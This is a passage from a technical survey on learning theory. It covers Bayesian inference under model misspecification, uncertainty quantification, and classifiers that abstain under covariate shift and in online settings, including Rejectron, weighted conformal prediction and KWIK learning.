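A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each model in its class. To get the posterior, it multiplies each model's prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the observed labels, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021) prove in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* that averaging the models' forecasts, weighted by the posterior, gives the best possible forecast by their measure of error if the prior correctly describes how likely each model is to be true.

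For thresholds without noise, the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space, so in the 12 per cent of samples described above, the learner gives probability 1 to the wrong label. Allowing for noise does not help much, and it removes the warning that an empty version space would give. Suppose that under the model each label flips with probability 0.1. An example above 0.9 with label 0 is then unlikely but no longer impossible, so the version space never becomes empty. With enough data, the posterior settles on thresholds near 0.5, which misfit the fewest examples. The learner then gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 at inputs above 0.9, where the true probability is 0. Its answers are right 90 per cent of the time overall, which matches its stated probability, but all of its errors are at inputs above 0.9, and more data only concentrates the posterior further near 0.5.

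The posterior concentrates on the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is the average of ln(true probability / model's probability) over outcomes drawn from the true distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions match.

The three-group example (η = 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5, with a base rate of 0.785) shows why. Let the learner consider only two models, one with η = 0.75 at every input and the other with η = 0.9 at every input. Each label 1 multiplies the odds of the first model by 0.75/0.9, and each label 0 multiplies them by 0.25/0.1. On average, an example therefore adds

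0.785 ln(0.75/0.9) + 0.215 ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.054

to the log of the odds, which is the difference between the two divergences. After 1,000 examples, the typical odds are about 10²³ to 1 in favour of 0.75. No input has η = 0.75, and the base rate isn't 0.75 either. The posterior compares the models only with each other, so evidence that both are wrong cannot make it less certain.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the learner also settles on the closest model in infinitely large model classes if the prior puts enough probability near that model and the class is not too complex, by a measure they adapt to misspecified models. Settling on the closest model is sometimes good enough. For example, they show that a learner who wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the right regression curve, meaning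 the average outcome at each input.

Exact posteriors are often too slow to compute, so practitioners use approximations. One popular approximation, the variational posterior, replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that the variational posterior, like the exact one, centres on the nearest model, so it has the same problem.

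### Credible sets of the wrong width

A 95 per cent credible set is a set of parameter values with posterior probability 0.95. In a smooth model that contains the true distribution, it also contains the true parameter value for about 95 per cent of large samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that this coverage guarantee fails when the model excludes the true distribution. The set's centre still approaches the parameter value of the distribution in the model nearest the true one, but its width is generally wrong.

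The posterior's width depends on how sharply the average fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. The estimate's variation from sample to sample also depends on the noise in the data. If the model is correct, the posterior's width matches this variation. For example, suppose the learner estimates a mean by assuming normal data with variance 1, but the true variance is σ². The 95 per cent credible set extends 1.96/√n to either side of the sample mean, while a valid interval needs 1.96σ/√n. If σ = 3, the credible set contains the true mean for only 49 per cent of samples, and collecting more data does not raise this figure. If σ is below 1, the set is too wide.

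A credible set of the right width may still describe the wrong quantity. In the three-group example, a learner who assumes that η is the same everywhere will get a valid credible set for the base rate, running from about 0.777 to 0.793 after 10,000 examples. No input has η in that range, so the set is useless for estimating η at a particular input.

### When the posterior does not even find the best model

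*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple regression problem in which standard Bayesian learning does worse than this. Each example depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is noise around 0. On tails, x and y are exactly 0. The learner fits polynomials of every degree up to 50 and assumes the noise is equally strong at every x.

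The best model in the class is the flat line y = 0, which gives the true average outcome at every x and has substantial prior probability. Yet as the sample grows, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predict badly, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the flat line. Standard Bayes performs well if the learner fits only the points with noise, or if the noise really is equal everywhere.

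The problem comes from averaging over curves. Each curve in the class has constant noise, but a mixture of wiggly curves that all pass near (0, 0) has little spread there and more elsewhere, which is closer to the truth than any single curve. The mixture can therefore assign higher probability to the data than the flat line does, even though its average curve is worse. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is fine if only the probability assigned to outcomes matters, but not if the goal is a good estimate of the average outcome or of that estimate's squared error.

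Their repair is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Setting w = 1 gives the standard posterior, and w = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In effect, n examples count as wn. Their SafeBayes method chooses w by how well the resulting posterior predicts each example from the earlier ones. With 100 examples, it picks a w of about 0.4 and predicts well. Choosing w by Bayesian methods does not temper the posterior enough, and ordinary cross-validation also does badly in this problem.

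A smaller w widens credible sets. For the normal data with σ = 3, w = 1/9 gives exactly the right width, but the learner has to find that value without knowing σ. With several parameters, one value of w may not correct the width in every direction. Tempering also doesn't add the true distribution to the model class. In the example with two models, the odds after 1,000 examples still favour η = 0.75 by about two billion to 1 when w = 0.4, down from 10²³ to 1.

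Grünwald and van Ommen show the failure in simulations but do not prove it for this problem. They say further study is needed to learn whether it occurs in real data. Their result does not contradict the theorems on convergence to the nearest model, because those theorems need stronger conditions when the model class excludes the truth.

### A wrong prior and a missing model

The effect of a wrong prior depends on whether it rules out the truth. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a learner's forecasts from the true distribution, averaged over T predictions. Their bound has a statistical term, which shrinks to zero as T grows, and a misspecification term. If the learner's prior and the correct one allow the same models, the misspecification term is the divergence between the two priors divided by T,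 so it also shrinks to zero. If the learner's prior rules out the truth, part of the misspecification term generally remains however large T becomes.

For a finite list of models, the extra error from a bad prior is easy to bound. If the true model has prior probability q, the learner's total expected divergence over all T predictions is at most ln(1/q), which is infinite when q = 0. When q is one in a million, the bound is 13.8, or an average of 0.0014 per prediction over 10,000 predictions.

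This gives a bound for abstention with two labels. If the average divergence is k, a standard inequality shows that the average gap between η and its estimate is at most √(k/2). The extra Chow loss at an input is at most twice the gap there, so the average extra loss is at most √(2k), which is about 0.05 for k = 0.0014. A learner that ignores the groups in the three-group example ends up with k = 0.099, which gives a bound of 0.45. Its actual extra loss at an abstention penalty of 0.2 is only 0.075, but more data does not reduce it.

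The effect of using a wrong model depends on what the learner assumes instead. Jeon and Van Roy consider a linear regression with ten features in which the learner ignores one. With a noise variance of 0.01, their bound on the average divergence levels off at 5. If the learner instead assumes a noise variance of 0.11, treating the effect of the missing feature as extra noise, the bound levels off at 1.2. The learner's forecasts are less overconfident in the second case, even though it knows no more about the feature.

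They also analyse a neural network of limited size that learns from data generated by an infinitely wide one. The misspecification term is at most 10(K+1)/n, where n is the number of hidden units in the learner's network and K measures how widely the true network spreads its weight over its units. A larger network reduces this term but needs more training data. If computation limits the number of parameters times the number of examples, their bound is smallest when both numbers grow at about the same rate.

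### Can a learner be trained to report its own ignorance?

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains when η is known, and epistemic uncertainty is the learner's lack of knowledge about η. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Because a predicted probability of 0.5 may reflect either kind, some methods train a neural network to output a distribution Q over the possible values of η and interpret its spread as epistemic uncertainty.

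In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show that the usual losses do not produce a spread that accurately reflects epistemic uncertainty. They use the simplest case, repeated tosses of one coin with an unknown probability of heads. They require that the spread tend to fall as tosses accumulate and that Q converge on the true probability.

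The first kind of loss draws a probability from Q and averages its ordinary loss. For squared loss and an outcome y, this average equals

(mean of Q − y)² + variance of Q.

The variance only adds to the loss, so the best Q always puts all its weight on a single value. After seven heads in ten tosses, it puts all its weight on a heads probability of 0.7, just as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000. The same holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy.

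A common remedy adds a penalty of λ times the divergence of Q from a uniform distribution. For cross-entropy, the exact minimizer is the posterior that a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would have after 1/λ tosses with the observed share of heads, regardless of the actual number of tosses. With λ = 0.01, Q has the spread appropriate to 100 tosses, whether there were ten or ten million. The penalty applies to every toss, so more data does not reduce its relative weight.

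Bengs and colleagues prove that a large λ leaves some spread forever. They also argue, incorrectly, that a small enough λ makes Q certain at once. No positive λ can do this, because the divergence of a single point from a uniform distribution is infinite. Their simulations also appear to use a different loss. For λ = 0.1 and above, the reported spread shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tosses, as it would if the penalty applied once to the whole sample.

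Applying the penalty once is a reasonable repair. With cross-entropy and λ = 1, it gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. But the spread then depends on the chosen prior and λ as well as the data. Bengs and colleagues think this is unavoidable. Labels are random draws that depend on η, so a learner can estimate η from them. But η at a given input is a fixed number, so there are no draws from which to estimate a distribution over it.

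### Why one label per input is not enough

A learner can see many tosses of one coin, but in classification most inputs occur once and have one label. The probability η of a positive label could be 0.5 at every input, or it could be 0.1 at half of the inputs and 0.9 at the other half, with no visible pattern to show which is which. If each input has a single label, the labels are fair coin flips in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two cases, however many examples it sees. A forecast of 0.5 is the best possible in the first case but is off by 0.4 at every input in the second.

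Assuming that η varies smoothly would again help, but if that assumption is wrong, the answer about the learner's ignorance may be wrong too.

A second, independent label for each input removes the ambiguity. Two labels agree 50 per cent of the time if η is always 0.5, and 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time in the mixed case. In general, if a forecaster states v and the two labels are Y₁ and Y₂, the product

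(Y₁ − v)(Y₂ − v)

has an average of exactly (η − v)² at each input. Averaging it over held-out pairs therefore estimates the forecaster's mean squared error against η itself. For the forecast 0.5, the result is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, and 1,000 pairs give an estimate within 0.022 with probability at least 0.95.

Pairs of labels make it possible to check how far a forecast falls short of Chow's rule, which single labels do not allow. The extra Chow loss is at most twice the square root of the mean squared error, so if pairs show that this error is at most 0.0025, the extra loss is at most 0.1 for every abstention penalty. But the pairs don't show at which inputs the forecast is wrong. In the mixed case, they show that better features could allow more answers, but the learner still has no way to choose those features.

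Johnson and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict pairs of labels, so its ignorance of η can appear as dependence between the two predicted labels. If η is known, the first label adds no information about the second. In the mixed case, a first label of 1 raises the probability that the second is 1 from 0.5 to 0.82, so the predictions of a model that has learned to predict pairs will show that η varies among inputs the model cannot distinguish.

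Ahdritz and colleagues develop this into higher-order calibration. The forecaster states a distribution over η, and the true values of η among inputs that receive the same forecast should follow that distribution. In the mixed case, a forecast of "0.1 or 0.9, equally likely" is calibrated in this sense, while a forecast of 0.5 with certainty is calibrated only in the ordinary sense. With k labels per input, one can check the averages of η, η² and so on up to ηᵏ.

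Two labels determine the mean and variance of η but not its full distribution. The last two rows below have the same mean and variance, and telling them apart requires a fourth label.

| Values of η | Share of 1s | Two labels agree | Three agree | Four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every input | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 and 0.9, half each | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.656 |
| 0 and 1, 32 per cent each; 0.5 for the rest | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.685 |

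The difference matters to a user who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of error on any input. For that user, even a perfect model of η should abstain on every input in the second row, but in the third row it could answer 64 per cent of inputs without error.

These methods need labels that are independent given the input. If two annotators copy each other or share the same misunderstanding, their labels agree too often, and η appears closer to 0 or 1 than it is. For many predictions, a second label does not exist, because the outcome, such as whether a patient survives an operation, can be observed only once.

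## What can be guaranteed when test inputs differ from training inputs?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a classifier in use receives inputs from the same distribution as the examples used to train or test it. This assumption often fails. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which show no signs of COVID-19. The paper studies covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes from P in training to some other distribution Q in use, while the labelling rule, and so each input's η(x), stays the same.

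In the realizable case, the consistent selective strategy keeps its zero-error guarantee under any covariate shift, because the guarantee holds at each input separately. For thresholds and other classes with a finite star number, it also answers nearly all inputs from P. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner) proves a related result for an adversary who alters inputs drawn from P. If abstaining on altered inputs carries no penalty and some classifier in the class withstands the alterations, a finite disagreement coefficient is enough for any kind of alteration. Classes such as intervals are harder, because a learner that must never err may have to abstain everywhere.

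### Why training data are not enough

Suppose the training inputs are uniform on the line from 0 to 1, which is split into a million equal cells. The test inputs all fall in one randomly chosen cell. A fair coin decides whether the true interval is exactly that cell or lies outside the line. A sample of 10,000 training examples misses the cell at least 99 per cent of the time, and when it does, every training label is 0 in both cases.

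Suppose the learner may abstain on at most 5 per cent of inputs from P. At least 94 per cent of the time, the test inputs fall in a cell that contained no training inputs but where the learner still answers. Any answer there is wrong with probability 1/2, so the learner gets at least 47 per cent of test inputs wrong on average.

The learner can solve this problem if it sees the test inputs, even without their labels. Thousands of them fall in a cell that contains no training inputs, which is suspicious. The learner can abstain on that cell, though it will then also abstain on one in a million inputs from P.

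### Finding the suspicious inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, Rejectron, for any class of finite VC dimension D. It takes m labelled training examples, m unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance ε.

1. Choose a classifier h that fits every training label.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still being answered. Call it c.
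3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with h's label.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Step 2 finds c by ordinary minimization of training error on an artificial data set, which contains m+1 copies of each training input with h's label and one copy of each test input still being answered, with the opposite label. Disagreeing with h on a single training input then adds more errors than all the test inputs together could, so c must agree with h on the training data.

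The bound on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true classifier agrees with h on every training input, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h answered more than a fraction ε of the test inputs incorrectly, the algorithm could have picked the true classifier as c and would not have stopped.

The bound on abstentions holds because the algorithm never abstains on a training input. Fewer than 1/ε classifiers, together with h, define the region where the algorithm abstains, so this region is too simple to contain many inputs from P without also containing a training input.

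For new inputs, let

ε = √(8D ln(2m)/m) + 8 ln(16/δ)/m.

With probability at least 1−δ, the classifier then gives wrong answers on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs from Q and abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs from P. For intervals (D = 2), with 100,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, these bounds are 8.9 and 4.5 per cent. As in reliable agnostic learning, the error bound is a fraction of all test inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains.

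No useful bound on abstentions can hold for every test distribution Q, because Q may consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on the training distribution P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. To compute this distance, take the inputs that are more likely under Q than under P and add up the differences in probability. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

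A guarantee based on the total variation distance between the training and test distributions can be very pessimistic. Suppose a mushroom classifier trains on 100 equally common species and is tested on ten equally common species, nine from the training set and one new. The distance is 0.91, but a classifier that abstains only on the new species answers 90 per cent of test inputs.

### What the guarantee costs

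The error bound shrinks like √(D/m), up to a logarithmic factor, while ordinary learning with perfect labels achieves D/m. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even if the learner knows P and Q. Suppose that P is uniform over 40,000 inputs, Q is uniform over 200 of them, and one of the 200 has label 1 while the rest have label 0. A sample of 5,000 training examples typically misses about 176 of the 200. If the learner abstains on those 176, it rejects 0.44 per cent of inputs from P. If it answers 0 on them, it probably mislabels the one exception, which makes up 0.5 per cent of inputs from Q. Both losses are far above D/m, which is 0.02 per cent here.

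A lower bound also shows that the number of unlabelled test inputs must grow as fast as the number of training examples. To keep errors and abstentions together below ε against an adversary who alters the test inputs, a learner may need on the order of D/ε² of each. The method also needs the test inputs in a batch, so it does not suit a learner that must answer each input before seeing the next.

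Realizability matters even more here than it did without a shift. If the best classifier instead errs on a share e of inputs under both distributions, the error rate on Q and the abstention rate on P add up to at least √(e/8) in the worst case, which is 3.5 per cent for e = 0.01. When Rejectron gives the training inputs a smaller weight, its bounds are also of order √e, but with large constants. For e = 0.01, they allow 30 per cent errors and 57 per cent abstentions even with unlimited data.

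Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. Half of the test inputs were ordinary letters, and the other half were thousands of near-copies of a few letters that the classifier had misread. A neural network that used only training data to learn when to abstain misclassified the copies. The simplified method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, then abstained on inputs that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable cut-off, it made few errors and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. This result supports using test inputs to decide when to abstain, but it does not test the theorem. A user without test labels also would not know which cut-off was suitable.

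### The best trade-off at a fixed penalty

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) avoids the slower rate by changing the goal. It fixes a penalty d for abstaining and minimizes the Chow loss on the test inputs, with no separate limit on abstentions under P.

Their method again starts with a classifier h that fits the training labels. It then chooses which test inputs to abstain on, possibly with randomization, to minimize the largest Chow loss h could have if the true classifier were any member of the version space.

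Every quantity in this problem is known, and a user can calculate the worst-case loss to within 1/m without any test labels. The true classifier is in the version space, so the actual loss on these test inputs cannot exceed that worst case. As long as the two assumptions hold, the worst-case loss is a certificate for this particular batch, and calculating it does not require knowing P or Q.

Kalai and Kanade also bound the loss in advance. Its average is at most

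d × (total variation distance) + 2D log₂(3m)/m.

This is because each test input can be treated as a draw from P that is then replaced with probability equal to the distance. Someone who knew which inputs had been replaced could abstain on exactly those, which gives the first term, and the usual bound for learning without a shift covers the rest. The method lacks this information, but it minimizes the worst-case loss over all choices of where to abstain, so its worst-case loss is at least as low.

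For intervals with m = 100,000, d = 0.2 and a distance of 0.1, Kalai and Kanade's bound is 0.021. Rejectron's guarantee implies a weaker bound of 0.118, but it holds for most samples, not just on average. Kalai and Kanade show that a high-probability version of their bound needs an extra term of order d/√m, because the number of test inputs outside the familiar region varies by chance.

The distance term is again sometimes too pessimistic. If P is uniform from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform from 0 to 1/2, the distance is 0.5, yet no input is more than twice as common under Q as under P. For a k the user chooses, Kalai and Kanade's sharper bound replaces the distance with the probability by which Q exceeds k times P, but multiplies the second term by k. With k = 2, the bound in this example falls from about 0.1 to 0.0015.

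| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Kalai and Kanade |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | few errors on Q and few abstentions on P | low Chow loss on Q |
| Assumptions | realizable, same labelling rule, unlabelled test inputs | the same |
| Rate, apart from the shift and logarithms | √(D/m) | D/m |
| Form of guarantee | holds for most samples | holds on average |
| Searches for a minimum-error classifier | fewer than 1/ε | a number polynomial in m |

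Both methods share a difficulty that the last row does not show. The real labels are perfect, but the artificial data sets contain flipped labels that usually no classifier in the class can fit, so the search is as computationally hard as learning from noisy labels. Kalai and Kanade's method also has to repeat the whole optimization for each new input outside the original batch. For linear regression, they give a polynomial-time version that does not assume a solver for the hard search.

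### How far a held-out certificate can drift

The certificates based on held-out examples do not need a realizable class, but a shift weakens them too. By the same replacement argument, a new input from Q can be treated as a draw from P, except with probability equal to the total variation distance between P and Q. So if a prediction set misses the true label with probability at most α under P, it misses it with probability at most α plus that distance under Q.

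Coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. For example, prediction sets might miss the true label for every input in one region and for no inputs elsewhere. If that region holds 5 per cent of inputs under P and 25 per cent under Q, the miss rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent, and the distance can be as small as 0.2.

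Certificates of selective risk are less robust to shift when coverage is low. In the earlier example, 10 errors in 500 answers certified a selective risk of at most 3.4 per cent. If coverage is 0.25, wrong answers make up at most 0.85 per cent of all inputs. A shift with distance 0.05 could raise this share to 5.85 per cent, and the selective risk would then be 23 per cent if coverage stayed the same.

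### Weighted conformal prediction

A user who knows how the inputs have shifted can correct for it. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of x under Q divided by its probability under P. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It changes how split conformal prediction picks its cut-off:

1. Give each held-out score the weight w of its input, give the new input its own weight w(x), and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
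2. Treat the new input's unknown score as infinite.
3. Let q be the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1−α, and output every label with a score of at most q.

If the ratio is right, the inclusion rate under Q is again at least 1−α, averaged over held-out samples and new inputs.

In the three-group example, the groups with η = 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5 made up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of inputs, and at α = 0.12 the sets missed 11.5 per cent of labels. If the shares change to 30, 60 and 10 per cent, the old sets miss 19.5 per cent. The correct weights, 0.6, 2 and 0.5, raise the cut-off enough that the sets for the 0.7 group contain both labels. The miss rate falls to 1.5 per cent, but only 30 per cent of inputs get a single label, compared with 90 per cent before the correction.

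The set also automatically lists every label when an input is unfamiliar enough. With 999 held-out examples of average weight 1 and α = 0.05, any input with a ratio above about 53 carries more than 5 per cent of the total weight by itself, which makes the cut-off infinite.

Weighting also makes the held-out sample less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb that estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the three-group example, 1,000 held-out examples are about as informative as 700 unweighted ones.

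A guarantee that holds for most held-out samples, not just on average, needs a further margin. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) obtains this guarantee by running the weighted method at a stricter level. Some bounds scale with the largest ratio, so the margin can be large. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Under a bound based on the maximum, 1,000 held-out examples count as about 48, compared with about 830 under the rule of thumb. The paper also certifies a level at which to cap large ratios.

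### When the weights are wrong

*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024), like the original method, assumes that the likelihood ratio is known. Users normally have to estimate it. The resulting loss follows from two facts above. If the user estimates ŵ from separate data and scales it to average 1 under P, the weighted method is exactly valid for a different distribution, the one whose ratio to P really is ŵ. The inclusion rate under Q can be lower by at most the total variation distance between the two, so it is at least

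1 − α − ½ × (average of |ŵ − w| under P).

Ignoring the shift in the three-group example means setting every weight to 1. The last term is then 0.3, the distance between P and Q. Estimated weights of 0.8, 1.5 and 0.75, which are halfway between 1 and the correct weights, reduce it to 0.15.

The user generally cannot check how large this term is. A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from an equal number of training inputs. If p is the probability that an input comes from the test set, the ratio is p/(1−p). A small error in p can change the ratio a lot, since p = 0.95 gives 19 and p = 0.97 gives 32. Certifying p at individual inputs faces the same obstacle as certifying η. Goldwasser and colleagues note that with M possible inputs, it takes on the order of √M samples even to tell identical distributions from ones that do not overlap.

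### When the labelling rule changes

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the labelling rule doesn't change between training and use. They note that this might fail if, for example, the law on which images are illegal changes. Suppose that inputs are uniform from 0 to 1 and that the label is 1 above 0.5 in training but only above 0.7 in use. A fifth of inputs then have a different label in use than in training.

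The labelling rule has changed but the input distribution has not, so the test inputs show no sign of the change. The consistent selective strategy answers almost everywhere and is wrong on about 20 per cent of inputs. Rejectron abstains on few inputs and makes the same errors. Kalai and Kanade's worst-case figure stays close to zero because the new rule is not in the version space. Every weight in weighted conformal prediction is 1, so the correction does nothing. The bound based on total variation distance still holds if one measures the distance between distributions of input-label pairs. That distance is 0.2, but one cannot determine it from unlabelled inputs.

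Some changes in the rule linking inputs to labels are structured enough to correct. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* applies the same weighting to label shift, in which the label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common without changing its symptoms. The weights depend on the label, so the user has to know the new label frequencies and assume that nothing else has changed.

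### Certificates from fresh labels

Without such structure, a guarantee requires labels from the period when the model is in use. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a window of the most recent N inputs, requests labels for a uniform random sample of them, and computes an upper bound on the average loss over the whole window. If the bound exceeds a cap, the system abstains or hands cases to a person, and may retrain or return to an earlier model. With probability at least 1−δ, the bound holds for all windows at once.

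This guarantee makes no assumption about how inputs or labels drift, because the only randomness it uses is the user's choice of which inputs to label. The user controls this choice, unlike realizability or a known likelihood ratio. The guarantee can still fail in practice if hard cases take longer to label, because the labels that have arrived are then not a uniform sample. The user also cannot certify an updated model with the same labels used to update it.

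The number of labels required is moderate. Certifying an error rate of at most 5 per cent with δ = 0.05 takes 59 labelled examples with no prediction errors for a single window. Splitting δ evenly over 1,000 windows raises this to 194 per window.

However, the certificate applies to the window, not to the next input. Suppose N is 1,000, the cap is 5 per cent, and the error rate jumps from 1 to 50 per cent. The average over the window exceeds the cap only after about 82 new inputs, of which the system gets about 41 wrong. Labelling every input immediately would not necessarily reveal a violation sooner, because the window meets the cap until then. A shorter window reacts faster but requires labels for a larger share of inputs. Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no violations of the cap in experiments on three data streams, but they define a violation by the risk in the window, so these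 results do not measure the harm done before the change shows up in that risk.

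## What can be guaranteed when examples arrive one at a time?

Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs before it answers any of them, and a certificate from fresh labels covers a window of recent inputs but not the next one. Many systems must instead answer or abstain on each input as it arrives. Theorems for this setting often assume nothing about where the inputs come from, so an adversary may choose each one after seeing everything the learner has done. Selective risk is undefined without a distribution, so the theorems instead bound the number of mistakes (wrong answers) and the number of abstentions.

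### Knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines the strictest version of this guarantee, called KWIK. An adversary picks the true classifier from a known hypothesis class and then presents inputs one by one. The learner answers or abstains, and sees the label only when it abstains. The probability that it gives any wrong answer during the run must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound, whatever the inputs.

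Li and colleagues had in mind learners whose choices determine what they see next. In their example, a traveller looks for the cheapest of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. After one trip along the middle route, ordinary regression may choose weights that fit every cost seen so far but overestimate the cost of the top route, which is actually the cheapest. The traveller then takes the middle route forever and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from those already seen, whatever the weights, and treats the others as unknown. It can meet an unknown cost at most three times, because each one adds an independent equation for the three weights.

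For a finite class, the consistent selective strategy from earlier in the report meets the KWIK requirements. Whenever it abstains, at least two surviving classifiers disagree, so the label eliminates at least one of them. With N classifiers, it abstains at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner abstains at most 379 times while learning which groups will fight, even though about a million groups could come in.

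The bound is much weaker for larger classes. Suppose exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs has label 1. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, point out that a learner allowed to err can answer 0 until it makes a mistake. That mistake identifies the true classifier, so the learner never errs again. A KWIK learner cannot answer 0 on any new input, because that input might be the exception. If the adversary presents the exception last, the learner abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,048,575 times for n = 20.

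### Allowing a few mistakes

Allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues let the learner see every label and make at most k mistakes. For k = 1 and N classifiers, their method takes a vote among the remaining classifiers. The learner answers with the majority if fewer than √N are in the minority, and otherwise abstains.

Each abstention before the first mistake eliminates at least √N classifiers, so the learner abstains at most √N times before that mistake. A mistake means that the minority was right, so fewer than √N classifiers remain. The learner then switches to the zero-error strategy and abstains fewer than √N more times, for a total of at most 2√N abstentions. Repeating the argument for k mistakes gives a bound of (k+1)N^(1/(k+1)).

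The table below gives the bounds for a million classifiers. Its last row uses a plain majority vote, in which every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining classifiers.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to try every floor from the bottom up, but with two eggs, 14 drops are enough for 100 floors. The puzzle's solution improves their bound for one mistake from 2√N to about √(2N).

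Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, suspected that the general bound could be tightened considerably. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact optimum for deterministic learners. For each class and each k, their extended Littlestone dimension is the largest total of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on a learner allowed at most k mistakes. Their algorithm achieves this number. At each disputed input, it computes the worst case that could follow from answering 1, answering 0 or abstaining, and picks the option with the best worst case.

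The dimension can be infinite, as it is for thresholds on the number line. The adversary can place every input in the gap where the thresholds that fit the labels so far disagree, and some gap always remains. A deterministic learner that is allowed only a limited number of mistakes then abstains forever.

Counting votes is also slow when the class is large, but some classes allow faster methods. Suppose a patient reacts to any meal that contains at least one of an unknown set of trigger foods, out of n foods. Sayedi and colleagues' method keeps a list of undecided foods. If the meal contains a known trigger, or only foods known to be safe, the answer is certain. Otherwise, the learner answers "reaction" if the meal contains two or more undecided foods and abstains if it contains one. The outcome after a wrong answer shows that at least two undecided foods are safe, and the outcome after an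 abstention shows whether one undecided food is a trigger, so a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most n − 2M times. With 20 foods it makes at most 10 mistakes, whereas the standard bound for a learner that never abstains is 20.

All these bounds assume realizability. Zhang and Chaudhuri relax this assumption by letting the labels differ from some classifier in the class on up to l inputs. They show that, for some finite classes, a learner that abstains only finitely often must then make at least l mistakes. For example, suppose the class contains only the classifier "always 1" and there are infinitely many inputs. The learner must eventually start answering new inputs, and the adversary can make any l of those the exceptions. Even one exception therefore rules out a zero-error guarantee with finitely many abstentions, although the only unknown is where the exception lies.

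### Random streams with inserted inputs

A fully adversarial stream is a pessimistic model of a setting like a clinic, where most patients come from the usual population and a few are unlike anyone seen before. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty study a mixed stream in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In each of T rounds, the learner receives either a clean input, drawn fresh from a fixed distribution, or an input inserted by an adversary. Some classifier in the class labels every input correctly, including the inserted ones. The learner sees the correct label after each round but never learns which inputs were clean. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs.

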